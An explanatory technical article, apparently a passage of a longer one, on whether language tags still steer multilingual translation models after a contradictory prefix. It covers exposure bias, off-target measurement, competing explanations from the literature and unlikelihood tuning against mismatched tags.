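# Do control tokens such as language IDs still steer a model when the text so far contradicts them?

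## How control tokens work and why a contradictory prefix is a hard case

A control token is a marker that developers add to a generative model's input to specify a property of the output, such as its language, tone or quality. The most familiar kind is the language tag, or language ID, which names the language a multilingual translation system should write in. Chat models, speech recognisers and some decision-making models use similar markers.

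These models generate text one token at a time, and each new token depends on both the control token and the text so far. Usually the two are consistent, but a model can make a mistake and then continue from it. If a model with a German tag has written three English words, the tag suggests that the fourth should be German while the preceding words suggest English, and the model saw almost no examples of such a conflict in training.

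### One sentence under two tags

A standard neural translation model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a fragment of one). The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, appends it, and runs the decoder again on the longer text. The prefix is the output written so far.

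Almost all such systems handled a single language pair until Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one model on many pairs at once. They left the architecture alone and changed only the data, adding an artificial token at the front of each source sentence to name the target language. To get "Hola, ¿cómo estás?" from "Hello, how are you?", the input was a "to Spanish" marker followed by the English sentence. Nothing named the source language, and all languages shared the same encoder, decoder and vocabulary. (Later systems often put the tag elsewhere, for instance at the start of the decoder's own text.)

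A French sentence from Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, makes a useful running example: "Les États membres ont été consultés et ont approuvé cette proposition." Under an English tag the model should write something like "The member states were consulted and approved this proposal." Under a German tag, the reference translation is "Die Mitgliedstaaten wurden konsultiert und sprachen sich für diesen Vorschlag aus." The prediction at step $t$ is

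$$P(y_t \mid x, \ell, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the source, $\ell$ the tag and $y_{<t}$ the prefix. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these terms.

At the first step, the prefix is empty and the source is the same under both tags, so only the tag can determine whether the first word is "The" or "Die". At the second step, the prefix "Die" is weak evidence of German, because "die" is also an English word. By the fourth step, the prefix "Die Mitgliedstaaten wurden" is clearly German, so from then on the tag adds no further information about the language.

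### Training on correct prefixes only

Developers normally train these models by teacher forcing, a method that *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser (1989). The model receives the source, the tag and the first $t-1$ tokens of a human translation $y^*$, and training raises the probability of token $t$. The loss for one sentence is

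$$-\sum_t \log P(y^*_t \mid x, \ell, y^*_{<t}).$$

Apart from noise in the data, the human translation is always in the language of the tag, so every prefix in training matches its tag.

In use, the model has no human translation to follow, so it continues from its own tokens, including the wrong ones. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch with training exposure bias. Earlier the same year, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, had explained that an early mistake puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, which leads to further mistakes. Their remedy was to choose at random, at each training step, whether to feed the model the correct previous token or its own.

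This remedy may not do much for language tags. A model rarely slips into the wrong language on the pairs it trains on, so its own samples would seldom put English words after a German tag. Ranzato and colleagues criticised the method because the training target is always the next word of the human translation, whatever the model has just written. That is a flaw for grammar, but it might help keep the model in the right language, because the target after a stray English word would still be German.

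Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice, and some think its role is overstated. The most relevant early measurement comes from Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German-to-English model on medical text, tested it on other subjects, and compared the probabilities it gave to correct translations with those it gave to random English sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few steps. After that, the random sentence scored about as well, so after a wrong start, the mismatch with the source barely lowered the probabilities of later words.

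Human annotators judged 33–35% of this model's translations of non-medical text to be fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1–2% for medical text. A training method that uses the model's own samples reduced the 33–35% to 26–29%, so exposure bias was part of the cause but probably not most of it. The experiment had one target language and no tag, but it does show a prefix outweighing the source text, another input that should have constrained the output.

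Something similar may hold in newer systems, though the evidence is thin. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured how evenly NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language translation model, spreads its attention over the content words of the source. The score was 70.7% under teacher forcing and 53.8% when the model generated text freely. They interpret the gap as sensitivity to the model's own errors and call the attention in free generation more diffuse, although by their definition a lower score means more concentrated attention. The model's attention clearly differs between the two conditions, but that difference may not affect the output language.

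### Trained and untrained directions, and how to score them

A translation direction is supervised if the training data included that source-target pair, and zero-shot if the data included both languages but only in other pairs. Johnson and colleagues trained a model on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish, then gave it Portuguese with a Spanish tag, and it scored 21.62 BLEU. A second model, trained in both directions between English and each of the two languages, scored 24.75, while translating in two steps through English scored 30.91. For Spanish→Japanese, a less closely related pair, direct translation scored 9.14 and translating through English scored 18.00.

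BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of these four shares, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

Zero-shot directions are the norm in this field because most parallel text has English on one side. OPUS-100, which Zhang and colleagues assembled, has about 55 million sentence pairs in 100 languages, and every pair includes English. That leaves 9,702 directions without any training data. One of them is French→German, where their baseline model translated the sentence about the member states as "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal."

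This is off-target output, meaning output in a language other than the requested one. BLEU penalises it but cannot identify it, since a perfect English translation and meaningless German would both score close to zero against a German reference. Researchers therefore run a language identifier over the outputs and report the off-target ratio, the share that it assigns to the wrong language. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses it in this form, with one label per sentence:

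$$\text{off-target ratio} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{lang}(\hat{y}_i) \neq \ell_i\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's $i$-th output and $\ell_i$ the language requested for it.

The identifier can flag correct translations and miss foreign words. Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, ran theirs on human reference translations and got off-target ratios of 2.7% on one benchmark, 4.9% on a version of OPUS-100 and zero on a third. In *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization* (2021), the researchers replaced 20% of the tokens in correct translations with tokens from other languages, and the identifier flagged only about 4% of the sentences. Translations can therefore contain many stray foreign words even when the ratio is near zero. The same paper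 also reports off-target output in supervised directions, on a smaller scale, so missing training pairs cannot be the whole explanation.

A single language label per sentence also doesn't show where the language changed. *LCS* (2024) identifies the language of five-word stretches along the output, which helps distinguish a translation that starts in the wrong language from one that drifts into it later.

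### A toy model of two redundant cues

Why can't one simply assume that training on millions of tagged sentences makes the tag strong? A very small model is enough to see the problem. Suppose that at each step the choice is between one German and one English word, and that there are two inputs. The tag is +1 for German and −1 for English, and so is the prefix. The log-odds of German over English are

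$$\log\frac{P(\text{German})}{P(\text{English})} = a\cdot\text{tag} + b\cdot\text{prefix}.$$

Under teacher forcing the two inputs always match. The loss on every training example is then $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, in which $a$ and $b$ occur only as a sum. Training can determine $a+b$ and nothing else. Here are three models with $a+b=6$:

| Tag weight a | Prefix weight b | P(German), German tag and German prefix | P(German), German tag and English prefix |
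|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

All three fit the training data equally well, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish between them. But after an English prefix, the first almost always continues in English, while the third almost always returns to German.

Something other than the data has to determine the row. In this model the loss has the same slope in $a$ as in $b$, so gradient descent that starts from zero raises both weights together and ends in the middle row. But a real prefix has many words. If the model has five prefix words, each with its own weight, the same argument gives six equal weights, and the prefix outweighs the tag because it has more words. If the weights sum to 6, the tag has a weight of 1 and the prefix words have a total weight of 5, which is the top row.

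Real networks are nonlinear, and their choice between redundant cues depends on more than the number of cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial classification tasks with two cues and varied how "available" each was, meaning roughly how large its signal was or how easily a network could extract it. When both cues predicted the label equally well (90% of the time), networks relied on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, they relied on it even if it was the worse predictor. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear models had almost none. The linear result is consistent with the toy model. The toy model's cues always agree during training, but the cues in these tasks sometimes disagreed, so the data could determine the weights.

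I̶t is tempting to conclude that the prefix must win.

The prefix has many tokens, and nearly all of them indicate its language. But the tag is a dedicated symbol with one meaning, so its meaning should be easy to extract too. The toy model does not settle whether the tag or the prefix has more influence, and only experiments on trained systems can.

It also leaves out the first token. The prefix is empty there, so the tag acts alone and training does determine its effect. If the decoder had to use the same weight $a$ at every position, the tag would therefore be strong throughout. A real decoder doesn't have to, so the tag can strongly influence the first word and have very little effect on the tenth.

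In 2016, Johnson and colleagues fed a model a weighted blend of two language tags, such as Japanese and Korean. The output mostly switched from one language to the other at around equal weights, sometimes in mid-sentence. They suggested that the decoder attends less to the tag as it moves away from the start, so the words already produced increasingly determine the language. One of their own examples fits this conjecture poorly. With a blend of 60% Spanish and 40% Portuguese, the output began with the Spanish "Aquí" but continued in Portuguese, so one Spanish word was not enough to keep the rest of the sentence in Spanish.

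### Three failures that look alike

A model with a German tag produced the sentence about the "Member States", which contains no German. At least three different faults could cause such an output.

The tag may be too weak to set the first token. The output does begin with "Les", copied from the source, so this fits.

Alternatively, the tag sets the first token correctly, but the prefix later overrides the tag. A name, a borrowed word or an unlucky random draw puts foreign text into the output, and the model continues in that language. The example fits this explanation poorly, because its first word was French and a dominant prefix should have kept the output in French, but the output switched to English.

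The third possibility is that the combination of source and tag never occurred in training. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019) analysed this case in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*. In English-centric data, a French source always comes with an English translation, so the source language predicts the output language as reliably as the tag does. Ideally, the output language would depend only on the tag and its mutual information with the source language would be zero (knowing one would reveal nothing about the other), but maximising likelihood does nothing to keep it at zero.

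They trained models on English paired with French, Spanish and German, and varied details such as the batch size and the initial weights. Almost all the models matched the baseline in the supervised directions, but quality varied widely in the zero-shot directions, where one variant failed completely. As in the toy model, variants that fit the training data equally well behaved very differently when the source and the tag conflicted. Zero-shot quality also tended to fall as the estimated mutual information rose.

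Telling the three faults apart requires changing one input at a time. The first test keeps the German tag and the empty prefix but replaces the French source with its English equivalent. If the first word is now German, the tag works in general and the problem was the combination of French source and German tag. The second test restores the French source and supplies the first few words of the correct German translation. If the model continues in German, the problem was in starting the output. The third test uses a supervised direction and puts English words after the German tag, so that only the prefix contradicts the tag. The source must not be English, or the model might just be copying it. The faults can also combine, since an untrained pair may weaken the tag's effect just enough that the model follows a contradictory prefix instead.

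### Two tests of reliable steering

"Reliable" can mean two things here, and it takes two tests to cover them.

The first test measures how often the model produces the requested language when it writes freely, as in normal use. This rate is one minus the off-target ratio, apart from errors made by the language-identification tool.

The second is the tag's effect when an experimenter forces a contradictory prefix on the model. The experimenter holds the source and the English prefix fixed, switches the tag from English to German, and records the change in the log-odds of a German next token. In the toy model the change is $2a$, which is 2 for the model with the weak tag and 10 for the one with the strong tag. The resulting probability also matters, because a tag can have a measurable effect and still fail to steer. With $a=1$, the switch raises the probability of German from 0.0025 to 0.018,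 a sevenfold increase, but the next word is still English 98 times in 100.

Researchers often isolate the prefix's influence by supplying the prefix themselves. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how models that describe images behave with reference text in each language and with their own words as the prefix. Zan and colleagues forced wrong-language prefixes on translation models.

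The toy model also shows how the two tests relate. Suppose the prefix input is the language of the latest word, and the model samples its words at random. While tag and prefix agree, the chance of a slip into English is about 0.0025 per word, however the weights are split, so about 7% of 30-word sentences contain at least one slip. With $a=5$, the model nearly always returns to German at the next word, and a sentence-level identifier would probably not detect the slip. With $a=1$, it takes more than 50 words on average to return, so in practice the rest of the sentence is in English.

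However, if the program always picks the most probable word, neither model ever produces English by mistake, and both score perfectly on the first test. The weak tag then goes unnoticed until English text enters the prefix from another source.

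## Giving a translation model a prefix in the wrong language

In 2023 Zan and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the second of these tests to find out why translation models so often ignore the language tag in zero-shot directions. They suspected exposure bias. If they were right, the tag would work only while the text so far is in the right language.

### Four combinations of source and prefix

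Their model translated between English and Romanian, Italian or Dutch. The training set had about 145,000 sentences per language, with the same content in all four, but the researchers trained only on pairs that included English. They put the target language's tag at the start of the decoder's input and only the source language's tag at the start of the encoder's, so the encoder had no information about the requested language. When this model wrote freely in the zero-shot directions, 19.2% of its translations were off-target.

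Zan and colleagues took 200 sentences and fed the decoder a complete text they had chosen instead of its own output. At each position, the decoder computes a vector from the source, the tag and the preceding words, and that vector determines the probabilities of the next token. They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours mostly stay close. If each requested language has its own region in the plot, the decoder's state depends on the requested language.

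They compared four conditions:

- **English source, matching prefix.** This is the normal training situation. The languages occupied separate regions.
- **Dutch source, matching prefix.** Dutch→Italian and Dutch→Romanian are zero-shot directions, but the languages separated here too.
- **English source, Dutch prefix.** The prefix now contradicted the tag, in directions the model had trained on. The languages still separated.
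- **Dutch source, English prefix.** The prefix contradicted the tag in zero-shot directions, and the languages mixed.

A contradictory prefix alone therefore did not stop the tag from steering the model. Zan and colleagues concluded that the tag can guide the model in any translation direction but becomes fragile in zero-shot directions when the prefix is in the wrong language.

### Problems with the comparison

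The two plots with matching prefixes are weak evidence that the tag has an effect. In those conditions the decoder received Italian text with the Italian tag and Romanian text with the Romanian tag, so the vectors would probably have separated even if the tag did nothing. The mismatched conditions are more informative because only the tag changes, while the source and prefix stay the same. The tag did affect the decoder in the third condition, where its state depended on the requested language even though the Dutch prefix was the same each time.

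The fourth plot also includes Dutch→English, which the model did train on. In that case an English prefix matches the tag, so this is ordinary translation. If the vectors for the Italian and Romanian tags lie among those for the English tag, the decoder was in much the same state as when it writes English because the tag is English.

Two differences between the third and fourth conditions could explain their different results. The direction went from supervised to zero-shot, and the intruding language went from Dutch to English. English is the hub of this dataset, meaning the one language that occurs in every training pair, so a Dutch source always came with an English translation. In the fourth condition, therefore, the source and the prefix both favoured English, and only the tag favoured Italian.

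The toy model can include this if the source becomes a third input. Suppose the tag adds 3 points to the language it names, the prefix adds 2 to its own language, and a Dutch source adds 2 to English. An English source adds nothing, because in training it came with three different output languages. The difference in points between two languages is the log-odds between them. With an Italian tag, the scores are:

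| Source | Prefix | Languages in the plot | Points for Italian | Highest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Italian | separate | 5 | 0 |
| Dutch | Italian | separate | 5 | 2 (English) |
| English | Dutch | separate | 3 | 2 (Dutch) |
| Dutch | English | mixed | 3 | 4 (English) |
| Dutch | Romanian | no data | 3 | 2 (English, Romanian) |

The weights are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Italian loses only in the condition where the languages mixed. The tag has the same weight in every row, so the result doesn't require the tag to be weaker in zero-shot directions. Testing the last row, with a Romanian prefix, would help distinguish the two explanations. The prefix should override the tag if the tag is fragile in every zero-shot direction, but not if the problem is the combined pull of source and prefix towards English.

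Separate regions in the plot show that the tag changes the decoder's state, but the next word could still be Dutch every time. Mixed regions are also ambiguous, because vectors that overlap in the two-dimensional plot may be easy to tell apart in the original space. Zan and colleagues did not report how often the next word was in the requested language.

Their prefixes were also entirely in the wrong language, whereas a model that slips may have written only a word or two in it. A model can also switch back and forth between languages. *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model partway through a training procedure meant to fix off-target output. Asked to translate a French passage about metals into Chinese, the model began with an English sentence, switched to Chinese for a single word meaning "of course",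 and then went back to English. A plot of results from wholly wrong prefixes can't show how often a model returns to the requested language or how long it stays there.

A cleaner experiment would use three models that differ only in their training pairs. The first would train on English-centric pairs, like the original. The second would also get Dutch–Italian pairs, making Dutch→Italian a supervised direction. The third would get Dutch–Romanian pairs instead, so that Dutch→Italian remains zero-shot but a Dutch source no longer implies English output. The dataset already contains the necessary pairs, because every sentence is available in all four languages. Each model would receive a Dutch source, an Italian tag and a prefix of one, three or ten words in English or Romanian. The researcher would record the probability that the next word is Italian, then let the model continue to see whether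 it switches to Italian.

### Learned links between source and output language

The explanation of Gu and colleagues, that the model learns to go by the source language and neglects the tag, does not involve the prefix. To estimate the mutual information between source and output language, they translated validation sentences under every combination of source language $i$ and tag, ran a language identifier to find the actual output language $z$, and averaged

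$$\log\frac{\tilde p(z,i)}{\tilde p(z)\,\tilde p(i)}$$

over the combinations, where $\tilde p$ is a frequency. The result is positive if, say, French and German sources come out in English whatever the tag.

Zero-shot translation can deteriorate during training. In one example, a model given a Russian sentence with a Chinese tag first translated it into Chinese, later into Chinese with some English words, and finally entirely into English.

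The link between a rising estimate and falling zero-shot quality is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the estimate comes from the model's own outputs and rises when the model produces off-target English. It therefore mostly measures the same failure as the drop in quality. Changing the training pairs is a better test of the cause.

Gu and colleagues also did this, though it was not their main point. They compared an English hub with a chain of pairs (German–English, English–Italian, Italian–Romanian, Romanian–Dutch), each pair with about 220,000 sentences. German→Dutch scored 17.8 BLEU with the hub and 24.0 with the chain, while German→Italian scored 17.2 and 21.0. German→Dutch improved even though the two languages are at opposite ends of the chain, which made the direction more remote from anything in training. German sources still came only with English translations, but English,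 Italian and Romanian sources now each came with two output languages, so the model needed the tag (or the prefix) to determine which one to write. It seems to have applied what it learned from those sources to German.

In *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model on German→English and English→French only, so the source language determined the output language and the language tag was redundant. On German→French the model scored 6.0 BLEU, against 31.7 for translating in two steps through English. They then added a task in which the model received an English tag and English sentences with some words masked, and had to restore the original sentences. The German→French score rose to 31.1.

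The extra task contained no German or French, but it made English sources lead to two different outputs, which the tag distinguished. This strongly supports the correlation account, although BLEU alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model writing in the right language.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues tested whether the pull is towards English specifically or towards whichever language is the hub. They trained models on six languages, using each in turn as the hub, with a million sentence pairs for each of the other five. Like Zan and colleagues, they put the target tag on the decoder's side.

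| Hub | Off-target ratio, zero-shot | Share of all outputs in the hub language by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| Romanian | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| Japanese | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| German | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| French | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Chinese | 4.3% | 4.1% |

Nearly all the errors were in the hub language, so the effect is not specific to English. The correlation account predicts this, but it does not predict the spread from 4.3% to 36.2%, because the source language predicted the output language equally well in all six datasets. Distance from the other languages doesn't explain the spread either, since Chinese and Japanese are both unlike the four European languages but had very different rates.

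With two hubs, such as English and German, the off-target ratio fell to between 0.1% and 0.2%. French sources were now paired with translations in either English or German, so the source language no longer determined the output language. The model made almost no language errors on French→Romanian, even though that direction was still zero-shot. The second hub also added training data, but that alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because a single-hub dataset of 36 million pairs in 50 languages still gave an off-target ratio of 38.3%.

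Directly changing the tag showed that even the model with English as the hub used it, though not consistently. With a French source and no tag, all the output was English. With a German tag, 60% was German and 40% English. With a French tag, 97% was French, although the model had never been trained on French→French.

Off-target translation was much more common when training started from mBART50, a model that had already learned to reconstruct damaged text in many languages. The output from French was then entirely English whatever the tag, and 94.8% of zero-shot translations were off-target. Adding a second hub still reduced this to 0.4% or less.

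### An encoder that does not pass on the tag

The third explanation puts the fault in the encoder. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* describes a model of 11 languages with English as the hub and the tag in front of the source sentence. Its off-target ratio averaged 29% over 90 zero-shot directions. Of the off-target outputs, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the source. (Wrong-language sentences in the training data can contribute to such copying, as *LCS* discusses.)

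The researchers gave the encoder the same French sentences with every language tag, averaged its output vectors for each sentence and plotted the averages with t-SNE. Only the Turkish and Romanian tags produced tight clusters. The vectors for languages with more training data overlapped with each other and with those for English. Such a vector gives the decoder little information about which language to write, so it is likely to write English, by far its most common output language in training.

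Shared vocabulary seemed to be part of the problem. Like most multilingual models, this one had a single list of tokens for all languages, so that "die" is the same token in German and English. Off-target output was more common between languages with similar token frequencies. To test this, the researchers gave each language its own tokens:

| Vocabulary | Off-target ratio | BLEU, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
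| Shared | 29% | 10.2 |
| Separate in the decoder | 5% | 12.4 |
| Separate in encoder and decoder | 84% | 2.1 |

When the decoder used separate tokens, the encoder's vectors also formed distinct clusters. The researchers reason that shared tokens weaken the link between the tag and the words the model must produce. Separate tokens restore that link, so training pushes the encoder to preserve the tag's information.

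In the last row, the encoder's tokens are separate too, so every source word reveals its language. The researchers suggest that the model then learns a false link between input and output language and ignores the tag. Gu and colleagues give the same explanation, so the researchers' most extreme result supports the rival account.

Another possible explanation for the decoder result is that separate tokens make the prefix a stronger cue, because each word in it unambiguously identifies its language. This should help a translation that starts correctly stay correct, but it might also make a wrong start harder to recover from. The study did not test the second effect, because it did not force wrong prefixes on the model.

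The benefit was also smaller on larger benchmarks. A lighter version of the researchers' method, which separates only some of the most widely shared tokens, reduced the ratio from 29% to 8% on their original data but only from 72% to 58% on 100 languages. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) retested this version on 41 languages, where the ratio fell from 48.4% to 43.0% in a smaller model and from 26.7% to 21.7% in a larger one. Shared tokens may contribute to the problem, but on this evidence they are not the main cause.

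*Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (Qu, Ding and Watanabe, 2024) examines the encoder in more detail. It had models "translate" sentences into their own language and used the resulting encoder vectors as a reference for how each language is represented. In supervised directions, the vectors moved layer by layer towards the reference for the target language. In zero-shot directions, they did not separate by target language and stayed mixed with the vectors for translation into English.

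This partly unites the two accounts. The correlation account concerns what the training data encourages, and the encoder account concerns where the damage appears. An encoder that has learned to prepare every German sentence for translation into English has learned the link that Gu and colleagues describe.

### Where the explanations disagree

The encoder account says that the failure happens because the encoder loses the tag. Unlike the correlation account, it predicts that a model whose encoder never receives the tag should fail in some other way, or not at all. But the models of Zan and colleagues and of Wang, Jiao and colleagues have the target tag on the decoder's side, so their encoders produce the same vectors whichever language is requested, and they still drift into the hub language. Off-target output therefore doesn't require the encoder to lose the tag. That loss is better seen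 as the form the problem takes when the tag is on the source side.

Exposure bias alone does not seem enough to cause off-target output. The two-hub models were trained by teacher forcing on correct prefixes, just like the single-hub ones, so they had no more practice with contradictory text, yet they produced almost no off-target output. This shows that they are unlikely to write a wrong-language prefix, but not that they are robust to one. Wang, Jiao and colleagues did not force English text on a two-hub model, though doing so would be very informative. If the model still followed its language tag in zero-shot directions, the mixing that Zan and colleagues saw would be mostly due to the source.

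A model can also switch to the wrong language after a prefix in the right one. At one stage of training, the single-hub model began a Chinese translation of a French sentence with the Chinese for "this is a very good opportunity", then continued in English with "admire the boreal aurores", even though the tag and prefix both favoured Chinese. The prefix account does not easily explain this single example, but a pull from the source towards English would.

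The prefix may still play a role. The source may lead the model to write the first few words in English, and those words may then keep the rest of the sentence in English. Zan and colleagues found that training on mismatched tags restored the separate regions in their fourth condition and reduced the off-target ratio from 19.2% to 2.5%. We would expect this if the tag's weakness against wrong prefixes mattered. But such training makes the tag more important in general, so it would also help if the correlation account were right.

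Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. Among translation models, *Registering Source Tokens* comes closest. It inserts a row of artificial tokens, called registers, between the source and the output. Each register begins as a copy of the tag, and together they encode the source's content. The output tokens can attend to the registers and the prefix but not to the source itself. Adding registers to the same architecture reduced the off-target ratio from 22.2% to 4.7% in the smaller model and from 19.0% to 3.7% in the larger one. The prefix remained fully visible and training still used only correct prefixes, so most of the errors could be removed without training on wrong ones. But the registers both strengthen the tag and restrict access to the source, and the result doesn't show which helped.

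Measuring attention is a poor substitute for such interventions. The language tag in NLLB-200 receives roughly 40–45% of the attention, but Mutisya and Mugane argue that much of this is an artefact, because attention tends to collect on certain tokens whatever their content.

Several newer studies intervene inside general-purpose models instead. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. Setting a small group of attention heads to zero made answers switch to English, although for Chinese another part of the model also carried the language signal. English again appears as the default when that signal weakens, as it did in the translation model without a tag. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) replaces the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, and identifies the language of the resulting output. Because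 it intervenes before the first output word, it tests how a model chooses its initial language and has little bearing on what happens once the output has begun in the wrong one.

*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* reports that internal differences between languages persisted when models continued their own text and shrank when the models were given reference text instead. This contrast held for all ten languages tested and for 71.1% of individual image–language pairs. Plots made with supplied text, like those of Zan and colleagues, may therefore miss differences that build up in normal use. But the study measures divergence in the models' internal states, which can be large even when the output stays in the right language.

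*Translation Heads* (2026) may have the most suitable method for the missing experiment. It looks for the attention heads in large language models that identify the target language. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts followed by the same partial translation, then copies internal activations from one run to the other and measures the effect on the next token. When the two prompts request different languages, the shared prefix must contradict at least one of them. Repeating this with prefixes in the hub language and in a third language, for supervised and zero-shot directions, would separate the effect of the source from that of the prefix.

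## Training against mismatched tags with an unlikelihood loss

Zan and colleagues blamed off-target output on contradictory prefixes, which almost never appear in training, so they added such prefixes to the training data. Their method, UNIONS (unlikelihood tuning on negative samples), gives the model a correct translation under the wrong language tag and penalises it for assigning that translation a high probability. The method takes little compute and removed most off-target output in their tests. It is less clear that a model tuned this way can return to the requested language after a slip.

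### A penalty first used against repetition

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the penalty to stop language models from repeating themselves. When a model continued Wikipedia passages by always picking the most probable word, about 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

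The usual loss raises the probability of the correct next word but doesn't single out any wrong word. Welleck and colleagues added a second term that does. At each step $t$ they chose a set $C_t$ of words the model should avoid, called negative candidates, and minimised

$$-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid y_{<t})\bigr).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applied to every word already in the text except the correct next word. With this loss, the share of repeats fell from 44% to 28%.

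The prefixes in this training still came from human text, which rarely repeats itself. Welleck and colleagues saw this as a limitation, so they also had the model write its own continuations and penalised the words in repeated sequences. This alone reduced repeats to 14%, and combining it with the earlier training reduced them to 6%. Training on the model's own mistakes worked better than training on human text alone. UNIONS uses correct human sentences that don't match the tag as its prefixes, not the model's own output.

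### Giving a correct sentence a false tag

UNIONS starts from a translation model that has finished its normal training. Suppose the data includes the French sentence about the member states and its English translation, "The member states were consulted and approved this proposal." One step of tuning works as follows:

1. Compute the usual loss on the pair with its correct English tag.
2. Draw a false tag $\ell'$ at random from all the languages except the source language (French) and the target language (English). Suppose it is German.
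3. Feed the model the same French source and the same English text, but with the German tag.
4. Penalise every English word in proportion to $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it.
5. Add the two losses and update the model.

For a sentence pair $(x, y)$ with the correct tag $\ell$, the total is

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, \ell, y_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t \log\bigl(1 - P(y_t \mid x, \ell', y_{<t})\bigr).$$

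The first sum is meant to preserve the model's ability to translate. The second needs no new data, because any sentence pair can be made a negative example by giving it the wrong tag.

The rule for drawing the false tag determines which conflicts the model is trained on. In English-centric data, a pair that translates into English always gives a zero-shot direction with an English prefix, such as French→German with English text. The languages mixed in this combination in the diagnostic plots. A pair that translates from English gives a supervised direction with a prefix in a third language, such as English→German with Dutch text.

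The negative examples leave out some conflicts between the tag and the text. The false tag is never English, so the model isn't trained to return to English. No example combines a zero-shot direction with a prefix in a third language, such as a Dutch source, an Italian tag and Romanian text. The negatives also don't include copies of the source sentence, another common kind of off-target output.

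The researchers also needed a rule for when to stop. Developers usually keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the lowest loss on held-out data, but here the held-out data covers only supervised directions and says little about zero-shot ones. Zan and colleagues instead measured how well the decoder's internal vectors separate by tag when a zero-shot direction has an English prefix. Apart from a constant factor, their score is

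$$\text{Sep} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} d(P_i, P_j)}{\sum_i d(P_i, \bar P_i)},$$

where $P_i$ is the set of vectors under tag $i$, $\bar P_i$ is their mean and $d$ is the average distance. A high score means that each language's vectors are close together and far from those of other languages. The researchers computed it on 100 training sentences and treated the model as finished once the score changed by less than 0.01.

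### How the penalty changes the next word

In the two-word toy model, this penalty would solve the whole problem, because making English less likely necessarily makes German more likely. With a German tag and an English prefix, the log-odds of German are $a-b$, and the penalty on the English word is $\log(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. The usual loss on a matching example is $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$. For any tag weight $a$, the sum of the two is smallest when the prefix weight $b$ is zero. The usual loss alone can determine only $a+b$, but adding the penalty makes training favour the tag over the prefix.

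A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and "not this English word" no longer implies "German". The gradient shows where the probability goes instead. The model computes a score $a_i$, called a logit, for every token and converts these into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. If $c$ is the penalised token, the loss is $U = -\log(1-p_c)$. The derivative of $p_c$ is $p_c(1-p_c)$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_c p_i$ with respect to any other. Dividing both by $1-p_c$ gives

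$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial a_c} = p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial a_i} = -\,p_c\,\frac{p_i}{1-p_c} \quad (i \neq c).$$

Gradient descent on this loss lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. It raises the other tokens' logits by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable alternatives gain the most.

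In this example, the tag is German, the prefix is "The member states", and the model strongly expects more English. The next table uses invented probabilities to show one large update, with a step size of 1 applied directly to the logits.

| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| were (penalised) | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.72 |
| have | 0.06 | +0.54 | 0.20 |
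| wurden | 0.01 | +0.09 | 0.02 |
| all others | 0.03 | +0.27 in total | 0.06 |

Most of the freed probability goes to "have", another English word. The German "wurden" gains very little, because its probability was low to begin with and nothing in the example marks it as correct.

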